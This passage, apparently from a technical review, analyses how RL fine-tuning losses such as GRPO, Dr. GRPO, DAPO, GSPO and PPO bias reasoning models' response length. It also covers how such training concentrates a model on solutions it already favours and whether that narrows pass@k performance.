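| Correct, 1,000 tokens (two of these) | +1 | rises | +0.00100 | rises |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −1 | falls | −0.00500 | falls |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −1 | falls | −0.00025 | rises |

The average length falls without the division, because the wrong responses are longer on average, but rises with it. The division even makes the long wrong response more likely, despite its negative advantage, because the update lowers the probability of the short wrong response so much that the lost probability spreads over all the others.

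In this simple model, the division raises the average length whenever the average of 1/length is higher among wrong responses than among correct ones. A few very short wrong responses are enough to make it higher, however long the other wrong responses are. If length has nothing to do with correctness, the two pulls cancel, and the average length doesn't change at first.

Like GRPO, all five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues checked divide the loss by the response length, although the PPO formula they are based on does not. The five include the widely used libraries TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same fixed length, so the division does no harm.

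### Giving every token the same weight

Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum response length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, its responses grew in both runs as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, responses kept growing only under GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong responses were much shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference. Because the early growth occurred under both algorithms, it must have a cause other than the difference between them, and the reward is the obvious candidate.

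Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the length division. Dividing by the standard deviation can't favour a short response over a long one to the same question. But it changes which questions dominate the update, and longer responses help on some questions and hurt on others. The length division could also explain why Gemma-2-2B-it's responses grew eightfold under plain GRPO while its accuracy improved slightly, though only a matching run without the division could confirm this.

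In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Correct responses grew only slightly during training, while wrong ones first shortened and then grew substantially. When they trained only on the model's correct responses, correct and wrong responses stayed at similar lengths. They conclude that the loss formula, not better reasoning, caused the growth.

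The length bias could explain why the wrong responses grew, but problem difficulty could also explain it. As a model improves, a growing share of its wrong responses comes from the hardest problems, and models often write more on those. The run trained only on correct responses also reached just 53.6% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for GRPO, so the two models differed in more than length. And the bias should make responses shorter when a model trains only on correct ones, as *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out, but their length held steady.

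Samineni and colleagues attribute the length bias to dividing the loss by response length, combined with GRPO giving every token in a response the same advantage. The shared advantage can't cause the bias by itself, because REINFORCE also uses one and doesn't favour short or long responses when their rewards are equal.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a different remedy. It adds up the contributions of all tokens in the group and divides by the group's total number of tokens:

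$$\frac{1}{|y_1|+|y_2|+\dots+|y_G|}\;\sum_{i,\,t}(\dots)$$

Under the token average, every token in the example with two correct responses gets a weight of 1/1,100. *DAPO* argues that under GRPO's rule, the model learns too little from good long responses and is barely penalised for bad ones, which often contain gibberish or repeated words. In the project's runs, GRPO's rule led to what the paper calls an unhealthy increase in length. Switching to the token average raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%, and *DAPO* says the main benefit was steadier training.

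Within a group, DAPO and Dr. GRPO weight short and long responses in the same proportion, because both give every token the same weight. They differ in how much each question counts. DAPO's divisor is larger for a question with long responses, so each token in those responses counts for less than it would under Dr. GRPO.

### Conflicting advice on averaging

Others argue that the token average has its own bias. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, split the update into parts from correct and wrong responses. In GRPO, the advantages of the two sides balance, but the token average also weights each side in proportion to the average length of its responses. If wrong responses are three times as long as correct ones, the wrong side weighs three times as much. *EviRover* (2026), which trains agents that examine images, makes a similar objection and adds that a few very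 long attempts can dominate an update.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, attributes the length bias to the token average and recommends averaging within each response first, which is the rule that Liu and colleagues identified as the cause. The guide explains that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty over many tokens, so each token is penalised less. That is true of the rule it recommends. Under the token average, each token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty regardless of the answer's length.

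Huang and colleagues' point is sounder, but the imbalance they describe mostly adds noise. A long response has more tokens, so its log-probability has more terms, and the true gradient includes all of them. If every response had the same advantage, the updates would cancel on average over many samples, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. In a group of 16 samples they don't cancel exactly, and long responses make the remainder larger. Averaging within each response reduces this noise but introduces a real length bias.

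Huang and colleagues trained two Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems, with mixed results. The token average reached the higher peak accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but averaging within each response gave the higher final accuracy in three. Final accuracies differed by at most 2.7 percentage points. Huang and colleagues found that the token average does better when lengths vary widely and worse when correct and wrong responses differ a lot in length. Their own method averages the tokens of correct and wrong responses separately, then weights each group by its number of responses. It had the highest final accuracy in three of the four comparisons.

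### Why GSPO can shorten responses

Group Sequence Policy Optimization, or GSPO, comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. It keeps the division by length and changes the clipping, the rule that stops an update once probabilities have moved too far. GRPO applies this rule to each token separately. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, use one ratio for the whole response:

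$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the response, and $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Once $s_i$ passes a limit in the direction the advantage favours, the entire response stops contributing to the update.

Averaging over many tokens keeps $s_i$ very close to 1, so the clipping limits have to be narrow. Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. GSPO clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, but it trained more efficiently.

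The sign of the advantage determines which limit applies. A correct response drops out of the update only when its ratio rises above the upper limit, and a wrong response only when its ratio falls below the lower limit (*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, 2026). Many projects set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one, a practice called "clip-higher" that *DAPO* introduced so that unlikely tokens could gain more probability. GSPO then discards a wrong response after a smaller change in its ratio than it does a correct one.

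*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that this asymmetry, combined with the division by length, shortens responses. Dividing by length favours shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones. In GRPO, clipping affects few tokens, and these two effects roughly cancel. GSPO discards more of the wrong responses, which weakens the second effect, so the net effect is to favour shorter responses.

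To test this, the project trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on the visual problems of ViRL39k with GRPO and with GSPO, changing only the loss function. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shrank under GSPO, so the loss function can determine whether responses grow or shrink. But GSPO changes both the ratio and the clipping, so the comparison doesn't show that the uneven clipping was responsible. Counting the clipped responses separately for correct and wrong answers would test that directly.

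The project's own algorithm, LUSPO, provides better evidence for the combined explanation. It multiplies each response's term in the GSPO objective by the response's length, $|y_i|$, which cancels the division by length in the gradient, and it keeps GSPO's clipping. Response length stayed stable on the same visual problems, so the clipping apparently doesn't shorten responses without the length division.

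The table below shows how much weight each algorithm gives a token in the two-response example, with a maximum length of 4,000 tokens for Dr. GRPO. It leaves out clipping and the number of responses, and only comparisons within a row matter.

| Algorithm | Token in the 100-token response | Token in the 1,000-token response | What the clipping drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | single tokens |
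| Dr. GRPO | 1/4,000 | 1/4,000 | single tokens |
| DAPO | 1/1,100 | 1/1,100 | single tokens |
| GSPO | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | whole responses |
| LUSPO | 1 | 1 | whole responses |

GSPO doesn't always shorten responses. The project also trained two text-only models, and their responses grew under GSPO, though more slowly than under LUSPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 2,611 tokens on validation problems after GSPO and 3,940 after LUSPO, and scored 11.8% and 14.7% on AIME 2024. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct averaged 6,757 and 11,014 tokens, and scored 76.7% and 83.6%.

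The training data could also outweigh the loss function. In the two GSPO runs described earlier, responses collapsed in length on ViRL39k alone but grew once the data included DAPO-MATH-17K. The project's explanation is that the added mathematics problems need more complex reasoning. GSPO's bias towards short responses is therefore weak enough for the reward to override it when longer responses are more successful.

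Although responses collapsed in length under GSPO and grew under GRPO, the model's average accuracy over six visual benchmarks was similar, at 43.6% after GSPO and 44.0% after GRPO. It reached 45.6% after LUSPO.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* also claims that dividing by length makes responses shorter when accuracy is high and longer when accuracy is low. This doesn't follow for GRPO, because the advantages in each group sum to zero at any accuracy. The claim is more plausible when clipping leaves the positive and negative contributions unequal.

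### PPO and the reach of the final reward

PPO computes a separate advantage for each token, and Fatemi and colleagues argue that the way it does so also links length to the loss. Write $V(s_t)$ for the reward that PPO's second network, the value network, predicts just before the model writes token $t$, counting from 0, in a response of $T$ tokens. For every token but the last, the change in the prediction is $\delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. For the last token, the actual reward $r$ replaces the next prediction, so $\delta_{T-1}=r-V(s_{T-1})$. A token's advantage combines its own change with all the later ones:

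$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the final reward affects earlier tokens. At the common value of 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives $0.95^{100}\approx0.6\%$ of the surprise at the end. At $\lambda=1$, every token receives all of it.

Fatemi and colleagues' theorem concerns the loss averaged over the tokens of one response. Let $R=r-V(s_{T-1})$ be the surprise at the last token, and suppose that no earlier prediction changes by more than $\epsilon$ from one token to the next. For long responses, they show that

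$$L_{\text{avg}}\propto\begin{cases}-\dfrac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}+O\!\left(\dfrac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}\right)&\text{if }\lambda<1\\[2ex]-R+O\!\left(\dfrac{\epsilon T}{2}\right)&\text{if }\lambda=1\end{cases}$$

When $\lambda=0.95$ and a wrong response has $R=-0.5$, the first term of the loss is 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000, so the longer response has the lower loss. For a correct response with $R=+0.5$, both values are negative and the shorter response has the lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long responses when the model fails and short ones when it succeeds.

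In principle, the error term could outweigh this effect. For a 10,000-token response, the first term is guaranteed to be larger only if the predictions change by less than 0.00005 per token. But this bound is loose because it allows every change to be in the same direction, whereas in practice increases and decreases in the predictions largely cancel when added up.

At $\lambda=1$, the first term does not depend on length, but errors in the predictions can add up over the whole response. Fatemi and colleagues found training at this setting slow and unstable. On four problems the model could never solve, the value network's targets began to grow out of control around step 100. On four problems it could sometimes solve, responses shortened, but this took many more steps than with $\lambda$ below 1.

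In their main experiment, Fatemi and colleagues ran PPO on four unsolvable problems with a limit of 20,000 tokens. The loss fell as responses grew, which they call direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth. But the loss is an average over tokens, and by their own theorem it is lower for longer wrong responses, so it would have fallen whatever made the responses grow.

### From a lower loss to longer responses

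The theorem compares the loss of responses that the model has already written. Training can only change the probabilities of tokens, and can't replace one of these responses with a longer one. The direction of that change depends on the gradient of the loss, and can differ from the direction one would expect from comparing loss values.

If every response earns −0.5 under plain REINFORCE, each update makes the sampled response less likely, whatever its length, but these updates cancel when averaged over many samples. An unbiased policy gradient does not favour any length among equally rewarded responses, so the growth in response length in Fatemi and colleagues' run must come from some way PPO departs from that gradient.

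Dividing the loss by response length makes the gradient favour longer responses when the advantage is negative. If every token has an advantage of −0.5, the division changes it to −0.0005 per token in a 1,000-token response and −0.00005 in a 10,000-token one, so each token in the longer response is penalised less.

The loss can also favour short or long responses when the value network is wrong, because the final reward has little effect on the advantages of much earlier tokens. Suppose the network predicts a reward of 0 everywhere, while the true reward is always −0.5. If the model ends its response now, the end token gets an advantage of −0.5. If it writes another 100 tokens first, the token that continued the response gets an advantage of only about −0.003. The model therefore learns to delay ending its response, although this never improves the reward. When responses are correct and the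 network underestimates the reward, the same mechanism favours stopping early. This can happen even if the loss is not divided by response length, but only when $\lambda<1$, because at $\lambda=1$ ending and continuing would both get an advantage of −0.5.

Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion about PPO can therefore be right even though the loss values don't establish it. Both mechanisms disappear if the value network learns to predict −0.5 throughout, because every advantage is then zero. Fatemi and colleagues expect its predictions to settle between zero and the true reward, because a KL penalty holds them near their earlier values. If the remaining error drives the growth in response length, a more accurate value network should slow or stop that growth on the same four problems.

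### The dispute over the denominator

Fatemi and colleagues agree with Liu and colleagues that GRPO favours short responses when they are correct and long responses when they are incorrect, but they reject Liu and colleagues' explanation. Liu and colleagues attribute the effect to the response length, $|y_i|$, in the denominator of the loss. Fatemi and colleagues reply that the numerator also grows with length, because it is a sum over the response's tokens.

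Averaging over more tokens doesn't generally make the loss value smaller, but it does reduce each token's weight in the gradient. Suppose one response opens with "The" and finishes in 100 tokens, while another opens with "Let" and takes 1,000. The first token determines which of the two the model writes. It contributes one term to its response's loss, with a weight of 1/100 for "The" and 1/1,000 for "Let". The longer response's extra tokens add terms to the sum, but they don't increase the weight on "Let".

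Fatemi and colleagues' own theorems support this reading. One compares the first tokens of two correct responses with the same advantage. If the two tokens start out equally likely, the theorem generally gives the shorter response stronger reinforcement, because the ratio of the two lengths is below 1. That ratio comes from dividing by response length in the loss. Without the division, the ratio drops out of the inequality and the preference for the shorter response disappears.

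Their other theorem on GRPO shows that lowering the end token's probability reduces the loss when the advantage is negative, and raising it reduces the loss when the advantage is positive. The proof holds every earlier token fixed. In a real update, a negative advantage lowers the probability of every token in the response, including a "Wait" that set off another round of checking. Making that word less likely shortens responses, so the theorem alone doesn't determine whether responses get longer or shorter overall.

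They also object to Dr. GRPO on practical grounds, because removing the length from the denominator makes the loss about 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. But Liu and colleagues recommend dividing by a constant such as the token limit, which brings the loss back to a similar scale.

### Training on problems the model can sometimes solve

If failures lengthen responses and successes shorten them, the difficulty of the training problems should affect response length. Fatemi and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on three sets of four AIME 2024 problems. Before training, the model's average solve rates on the three sets were 37.5%, 25% and 16%. Responses became shorter on all three sets as accuracy rose, with both PPO and GRPO.

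The result fits the theory, but we would also expect it if the loss formula favoured neither short nor long responses. The same model's correct responses on AIME 2024 averaged 7,462 tokens and its wrong ones 14,269, so replacing wrong responses with correct ones would probably shorten the average anyway. The middle set also shares two problems with each of the others. Responses grew longer on the four unsolvable problems, and this contrast is more informative because the reward there could not favour any length.

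From this contrast, Fatemi and colleagues derive a training method with two phases. The first uses hard problems to improve the model's reasoning, and they expect responses to grow. The second uses a few problems that the model sometimes solves, to make its responses concise. Existing reasoning models have in effect been through the first phase, so they applied only the second to two of them, using PPO and eight difficult problems from the MATH training set. It took fewer than 60 training steps. The results were:

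| Benchmark | 1.5B: tokens | 1.5B: accuracy | 7B: tokens | 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 3,718 → 2,041 | 92.9% → 90.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 10,510 → 6,632 | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 5,674 → 3,220 | 89.4% → 88.1% |
| MMLU-STEM | 2,597 → 821 | 40.6% → 53.1% | 1,093 → 701 | 50.7% → 58.1% |
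| Average | 6,848 → 3,119 | 57.0% → 58.4% | 5,249 → 3,149 | 71.6% → 72.1% |

Fatemi and colleagues report that accuracy held steady or improved, but the improvement comes entirely from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and engineering questions. Both models scored lower on all three mathematics tests, with the average falling from 62.4% to 60.1% for the smaller model and from 78.5% to 76.7% for the larger one. The MMLU-STEM gain may partly reflect answer format rather than better reasoning, because the reward penalised responses without a boxed final answer. Fatemi and colleagues chose checkpoints that gave short responses with reasonable accuracy, so the table shows one point on the trade-off between length and accuracy.

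Those scores come from random sampling at a temperature of 0.6. When the smaller model always chose its most probable token instead, the extra training raised its accuracy from 70% to 81% on MATH500 and from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024. The training seems to have made the model less dependent on random sampling, which helped most where the original model did worst.

GRPO was less reliable on the same eight problems. Responses shortened in the first half of training, but length and accuracy then fluctuated. Fatemi and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which dominates the loss once the model solves every problem and the advantages vanish.

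The shortening under PPO is too large to come only from having fewer long, wrong responses. On MATH500, the smaller model's correct responses averaged 3,518 tokens before the extra training. Afterwards, its responses, correct and wrong together, averaged 1,965 tokens, and 81% were correct. Even if the wrong ones had contained no tokens, the correct ones could have averaged at most $1{,}965/0.81\approx2{,}426$. Correct responses therefore became at least 31% shorter, with no gain in accuracy on this benchmark. That could be a bias in the strict sense, since the PPO loss does favour short successes. But the model was rewarded on the eight training problems, where shorter responses may have been more accurate. Repeating the run with an unbiased gradient on the same eight problems would show how much of the shortening the loss formula caused.

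## Why training prefers solutions the model already finds likely

When a model can solve a problem by two equally accurate methods, training can shift it towards the one it already uses more often. This can happen even when the loss formula gives every token the same weight, so that neither the reward nor the formula favours either method.

### The likelier solution gains faster

Treat the model's choice of method as a single draw from a few options. Each option $i$ has an adjustable score $z_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. A policy-gradient update with step size $\eta$ changes each logit by

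$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,p_i\,(A_i-\bar A)$$

where $A_i$ is the option's advantage and $\bar A$ is the average advantage, weighted by probability. Wu and colleagues' bandit argument uses the same gradient for lengths. The factor $p_i$ appears because the model learns only from responses it samples. If it samples one method five times as often as another, that method's logit gets five times as many pushes.

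Suppose a model solves a problem by a long, familiar method 10% of the time and by a short, rare method 2% of the time. Both methods are always right, and the other 88% of attempts are wrong. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 0.12. The first update therefore moves the familiar method's logit by $0.10\times0.88=0.088$ and the rare method's by $0.02\times0.88=0.0176$, each multiplied by the step size. With a step size of 5, the probabilities change as follows:

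| Updates | Long, familiar method | Short, rare method | Wrong answers | Odds, familiar to rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 88.0% | 5 to 1 |
| 1 | 22.3% | 3.1% | 74.6% | 7 to 1 |
| 2 | 61.3% | 4.2% | 34.5% | 15 to 1 |
| 3 | 91.8% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 39 to 1 |
| 4 | 94.6% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 50 to 1 |

The rare method never fails, yet its probability doubles at first, while the wrong answers become less likely, and then drops below its starting value. It drops because probabilities must sum to one, and the familiar method's logit grows so fast that the rare method loses probability too. The probabilities change in nearly the same way when the steps are smaller.

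Length plays no part in this calculation. If the familiar method takes 1,000 tokens and the other takes 200, the average correct response grows from 867 tokens to 984. If the lengths are swapped, the average falls from 333 to 216. The shift in odds earns no extra reward, so it is a bias in the strict sense, but it favours the familiar method whichever method is shorter.

The choice between the two methods happens at the token where they diverge. Training's preference depends on the probabilities of the two branches at that point, so a long method is not at a disadvantage merely because any particular long string is improbable.

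Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the same effect for GRPO. In their analysis, the log-odds between two correct strategies grow at each update in proportion to the difference between their probabilities. Chance can also create the initial difference. In a small simulated policy whose correct outputs started out equally likely, GRPO still ended up producing only one of them, whichever the early batches happened to contain more often.

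Lochab and colleagues also argue that a strategy cannot recover once its probability is far below one divided by the group size. A strategy with a probability of 2% appears in only 15% of groups of eight responses, and the other groups don't directly reinforce it. This claim is probably too strong for a real network, because training on other problems can make a rare strategy more likely again.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that when every correct response is rewarded, each one gains probability in proportion to its probability under the starting model. This multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the odds in the example would stay at 5 to 1. The odds widen when likelier responses are also more likely to be among those that training reinforces, which the paper calls selection bias.

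### Easy and hard chains in a tree of statements

Bu and colleagues extend the argument from one choice to a chain of choices. In their setup, a chain of thought passes through $L$ layers of statements. The pretrained model moves from each statement either to one of up to $M$ likely successors, with a probability of about $1/M$ each, or to an unlikely one, with a probability far below $1/M^2$. A chain is hard if it contains at least one unlikely move.

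Bu and colleagues also distinguish chains that are "valid" for a task from chains that are "correct" for a particular question. In one of their examples, a model could decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11 by comparing the numbers from left to right or by doing the arithmetic, and both chains give the right answer. Both are valid for the task of comparing numbers, but only the arithmetic is correct when the question is whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0. They assume that the share of questions a valid chain solves is proportional to how likely the starting model is to write it.

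The proof concerns a statement where an easy chain and a hard chain diverge. Because the easy chain solves more questions, the advantage of its next statement is higher by at least a fixed amount. That statement is also more likely, so the factor $p_i$ favors it too. Each update therefore lowers the odds of the hard continuation relative to the easy one, and the gap compounds.

From this, Bu and colleagues prove that enough training pushes the probability of every valid hard chain below any chosen threshold $\epsilon>0$. A question that only hard chains can solve then has a success rate of at most $\epsilon$. The theorem covers REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty, and RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. It assumes at least on the order of $L^2M^L\log(ML/\epsilon)/\eta$ updates, which may be a great deal of training. With $M=10$ likely successors and $L=6$ layers,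 $M^L$ alone is a million.

Their simulation is much smaller, with four layers of two statements each and 1,000 updates. It gave these results on the task used for training:

| Training method | Easy chains | Hard chains | Invalid chains | Hard chains as a share of valid ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 27% |
| REINFORCE | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 4% |
| RAFT | 95.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2% |
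| PPO | 91.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 6% |
| With rejection of easy chains | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% | 26% |

Training without rejection turned most of the invalid chains into easy ones. Hard chains also became rarer in absolute terms, by a third under PPO and 71% under RAFT.

The last row shows the remedy that Bu and colleagues propose. The algorithm discards any sampled chain whose probability under the current model is already above $(1-\epsilon)/M$, so common chains stop gaining probability. The paper proves that every valid hard chain then eventually reaches a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)/M$. With $M=10$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, 32 samples would be enough for a 95% chance of solving any question that has a correct chain. In the simulation, rejection kept the balance between easy and hard chains almost unchanged, but a third of all chains were still invalid after training.

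Bu and colleagues motivate this rule with the common practice of dropping questions on which every sampled response is correct. GRPO already gives responses to those questions an advantage of zero, so dropping them mainly makes room in the batch for other questions. The rule goes further by rejecting individual correct chains because they are common, so those chains are not reinforced even when other attempts at the same question failed.

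### How much the tree model assumes

The model in this theory has access to a question's type but not its particular numbers, so it can't do arithmetic for one comparison and read left to right for another. It earns the highest average reward by always writing the chain that solves the most questions, and by assumption that chain is an easy one.

In the simulation, the easy chain solves 72.8% of questions, and the three hard chains each solve between 0.7% and 13.2%. These rates imply an average accuracy of about 69% after REINFORCE and 36% to 38% with rejection. The collapse onto easy chains therefore increases the reward, so most of what Bu and colleagues call a simplicity bias is not strictly a bias. A practical language model reads the whole question and can learn when the arithmetic is necessary.

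Training can favour a less likely solution if likelier solutions are not also more often correct. In the earlier example of four-step and ten-step solutions, training favoured the four-step one, which the model used only 10% of the time, because it was more accurate.

The theory also overstates how much training reinforces rare chains, because the theorem uses the exact average gradient, which includes a contribution from every chain, however improbable. Real training samples only a handful of responses to each question, and a rare chain is usually not among them. Bu and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large language models.

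### What trained models amplify

Before most work on reasoning models, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) studied a related kind of familiarity in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They used PPO to train GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The reward favoured positive text if the prompt had a target feature, in one version a rating above 6 out of 10, and negative text otherwise. In the training prompts, the target could be accompanied by an irrelevant feature, the word "review" before the rating. If the two always appeared together, the model could earn the full reward by relying on either.

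Cruz and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the target feature and another to detect an irrelevant one, and counted a feature as more "extractable" if its classifier learned it quickly. When the training prompts gave no way to tell the two features apart, models whose target was relatively easy to extract were more likely to rely on it, while the others tended to follow the irrelevant feature. Adding prompts with only the irrelevant feature corrected the mistake, but more were needed when the target was harder to extract. They made up 1% of the training prompts in one task, 5% in another and 50% in a third. The experiment supports the idea that training prefers features that pretraining has made easy to detect, but it concerns how a model reads a prompt and has no bearing on how long its reasoning becomes.

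In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch so that they knew which solution formats each model had seen. Their data included TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, whose solutions to mathematics problems are written as code in two recognisable styles, and OpenMathInstruct2, whose solutions are in ordinary prose. They then trained a 150-million-parameter model with PPO on GSM8K word problems. Before the end of the first pass through the problems, the model was writing almost only TinyGSM-style code. Its largest gain in accuracy came at the same time.

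In a run with only TinyGSM in the pretraining data, the model also converged on one style of quotation mark around the description at the top of each program. The quotation marks can't change the program's answer, so the reward didn't depend on which style the model used. This closely matches the softmax calculation, in which training concentrates on one of several equally correct options.

However, a format's initial frequency did not determine whether the model converged on it. One model started with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but converged on TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with a similar mix but converged on OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start. Its accuracy dropped. A model with a billion parameters moved to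 prose, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM.

With fixed accuracies, the most accurate option should eventually win, so the softmax calculation can't produce these last two results. But accuracy within a format can change during training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to answer in prose, while the smaller one relied on simpler, more predictable code. In most of their runs, the winning format was the one with the highest accuracy after pretraining.

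### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) describe a broader preference for solutions the model already finds likely in *RL's Razor*, presented at ICLR in 2026. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers from an outside source. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with no KL penalty. As the models trained this way improved on the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost much more of their earlier ability.

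They traced the difference to the source of the training responses rather than to the penalty for wrong answers. A version of REINFORCE that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that learned from both good and bad answers written in advance behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the policy closest to the starting model among all those that are always right. Distance here is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\text{new probability}/\text{old probability})$ over the new policy's responses. If the model can represent any set of probabilities, the closest policy removes the wrong answers and scales up the rest by the same factor. In the example with two methods, it would use the familiar method 83% of the time and the rare one 17%, keeping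 the odds at 5 to 1. The softmax updates widened them to 50 to 1.

The two results rest on different descriptions of an update. The theorem treats training as a series of complete moves to the nearest suitable policy, while a plain gradient step moves rare options less. They also differ less in KL divergence than the odds suggest:

| Final policy | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|
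| Both methods, odds of 5 to 1 | $\ln(1/0.12)\approx2.12$ |
| Familiar method only | $\ln(1/0.10)\approx2.30$ |
| Rare method only | $\ln(1/0.02)\approx3.91$ |

Dropping the rare method adds only 0.18, so a model can stay close to its starting point and still lose nearly all its rare solutions. An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues is consistent with this. On a small image-labelling task where they could calculate the closest perfect policy exactly, supervised fine-tuning on that policy's answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that reinforcement learning came near the closest policy without reaching it.

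Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forget little, but they measured forgetting on benchmarks largely unrelated to the new task. By contrast, in Bu and colleagues' simulation, REINFORCE training on one task cut valid chains for a second task from 21% to 2.4%. The two simulated tasks run through the same few statements but need different endings, so improving one directly damages the other.

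### Whether training narrows what a model can solve

If training removes rare correct solutions, a trained model should do worse than its starting model when both get many attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

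A problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts contributes only 0.01 to pass@1 but 0.92 to pass@256, so a large $k$ reveals rare solutions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started the debate by reporting that trained models score higher than their starting models when $k$ is small, but that the starting models often catch up or overtake them when $k$ is large.

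Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, looked for problems that a model gets worse at solving after training. GRPO training on olympiad-level mathematics raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B from 10.2% to 25.1%, averaged over three runs, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about the size of the variation between runs. But pass@256 fell by 39 points on "boundary" problems, which the starting model solved in under 10% of single attempts but had a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts.

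Zhou's explanation is that most groups of samples for a boundary problem contain no correct response and so give no training signal, while updates from other problems make the model more likely to use its usual approach. The number of problems lost is less certain than where the losses occur, because Zhou lists 654 lost problems in the boundary group but only 201 across all groups, and the two counts can't both describe the same set of problems.

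*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan et al., 2026) interprets such a fall differently. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already close to 1. Further training on the problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model on the solutions it already favours. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the MATH training set. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

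During the same training, the model began to solve some problems on which the starting model had failed all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the starting model had solved. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, because a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 on a problem has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In their second experiment, which does not depend on classifying problems this way, Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems for which all eight samples were wrong. Its pass@256 rose above the starting model's on both harder benchmarks.

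GRPO would learn nothing from those groups, because every advantage would be zero. Yuan and colleagues instead gave each wrong response a reward of −1 with no baseline, so the updates moved probability from the model's usual wrong answers to other responses, including rare correct ones. They then built a method that focuses training on problems with few or no successes. It raised pass@1 on all four of their benchmarks. On three of them, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the starting model's. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. Narrowing therefore seems to depend on which problems training keeps reinforcing, and developers can largely avoid it.

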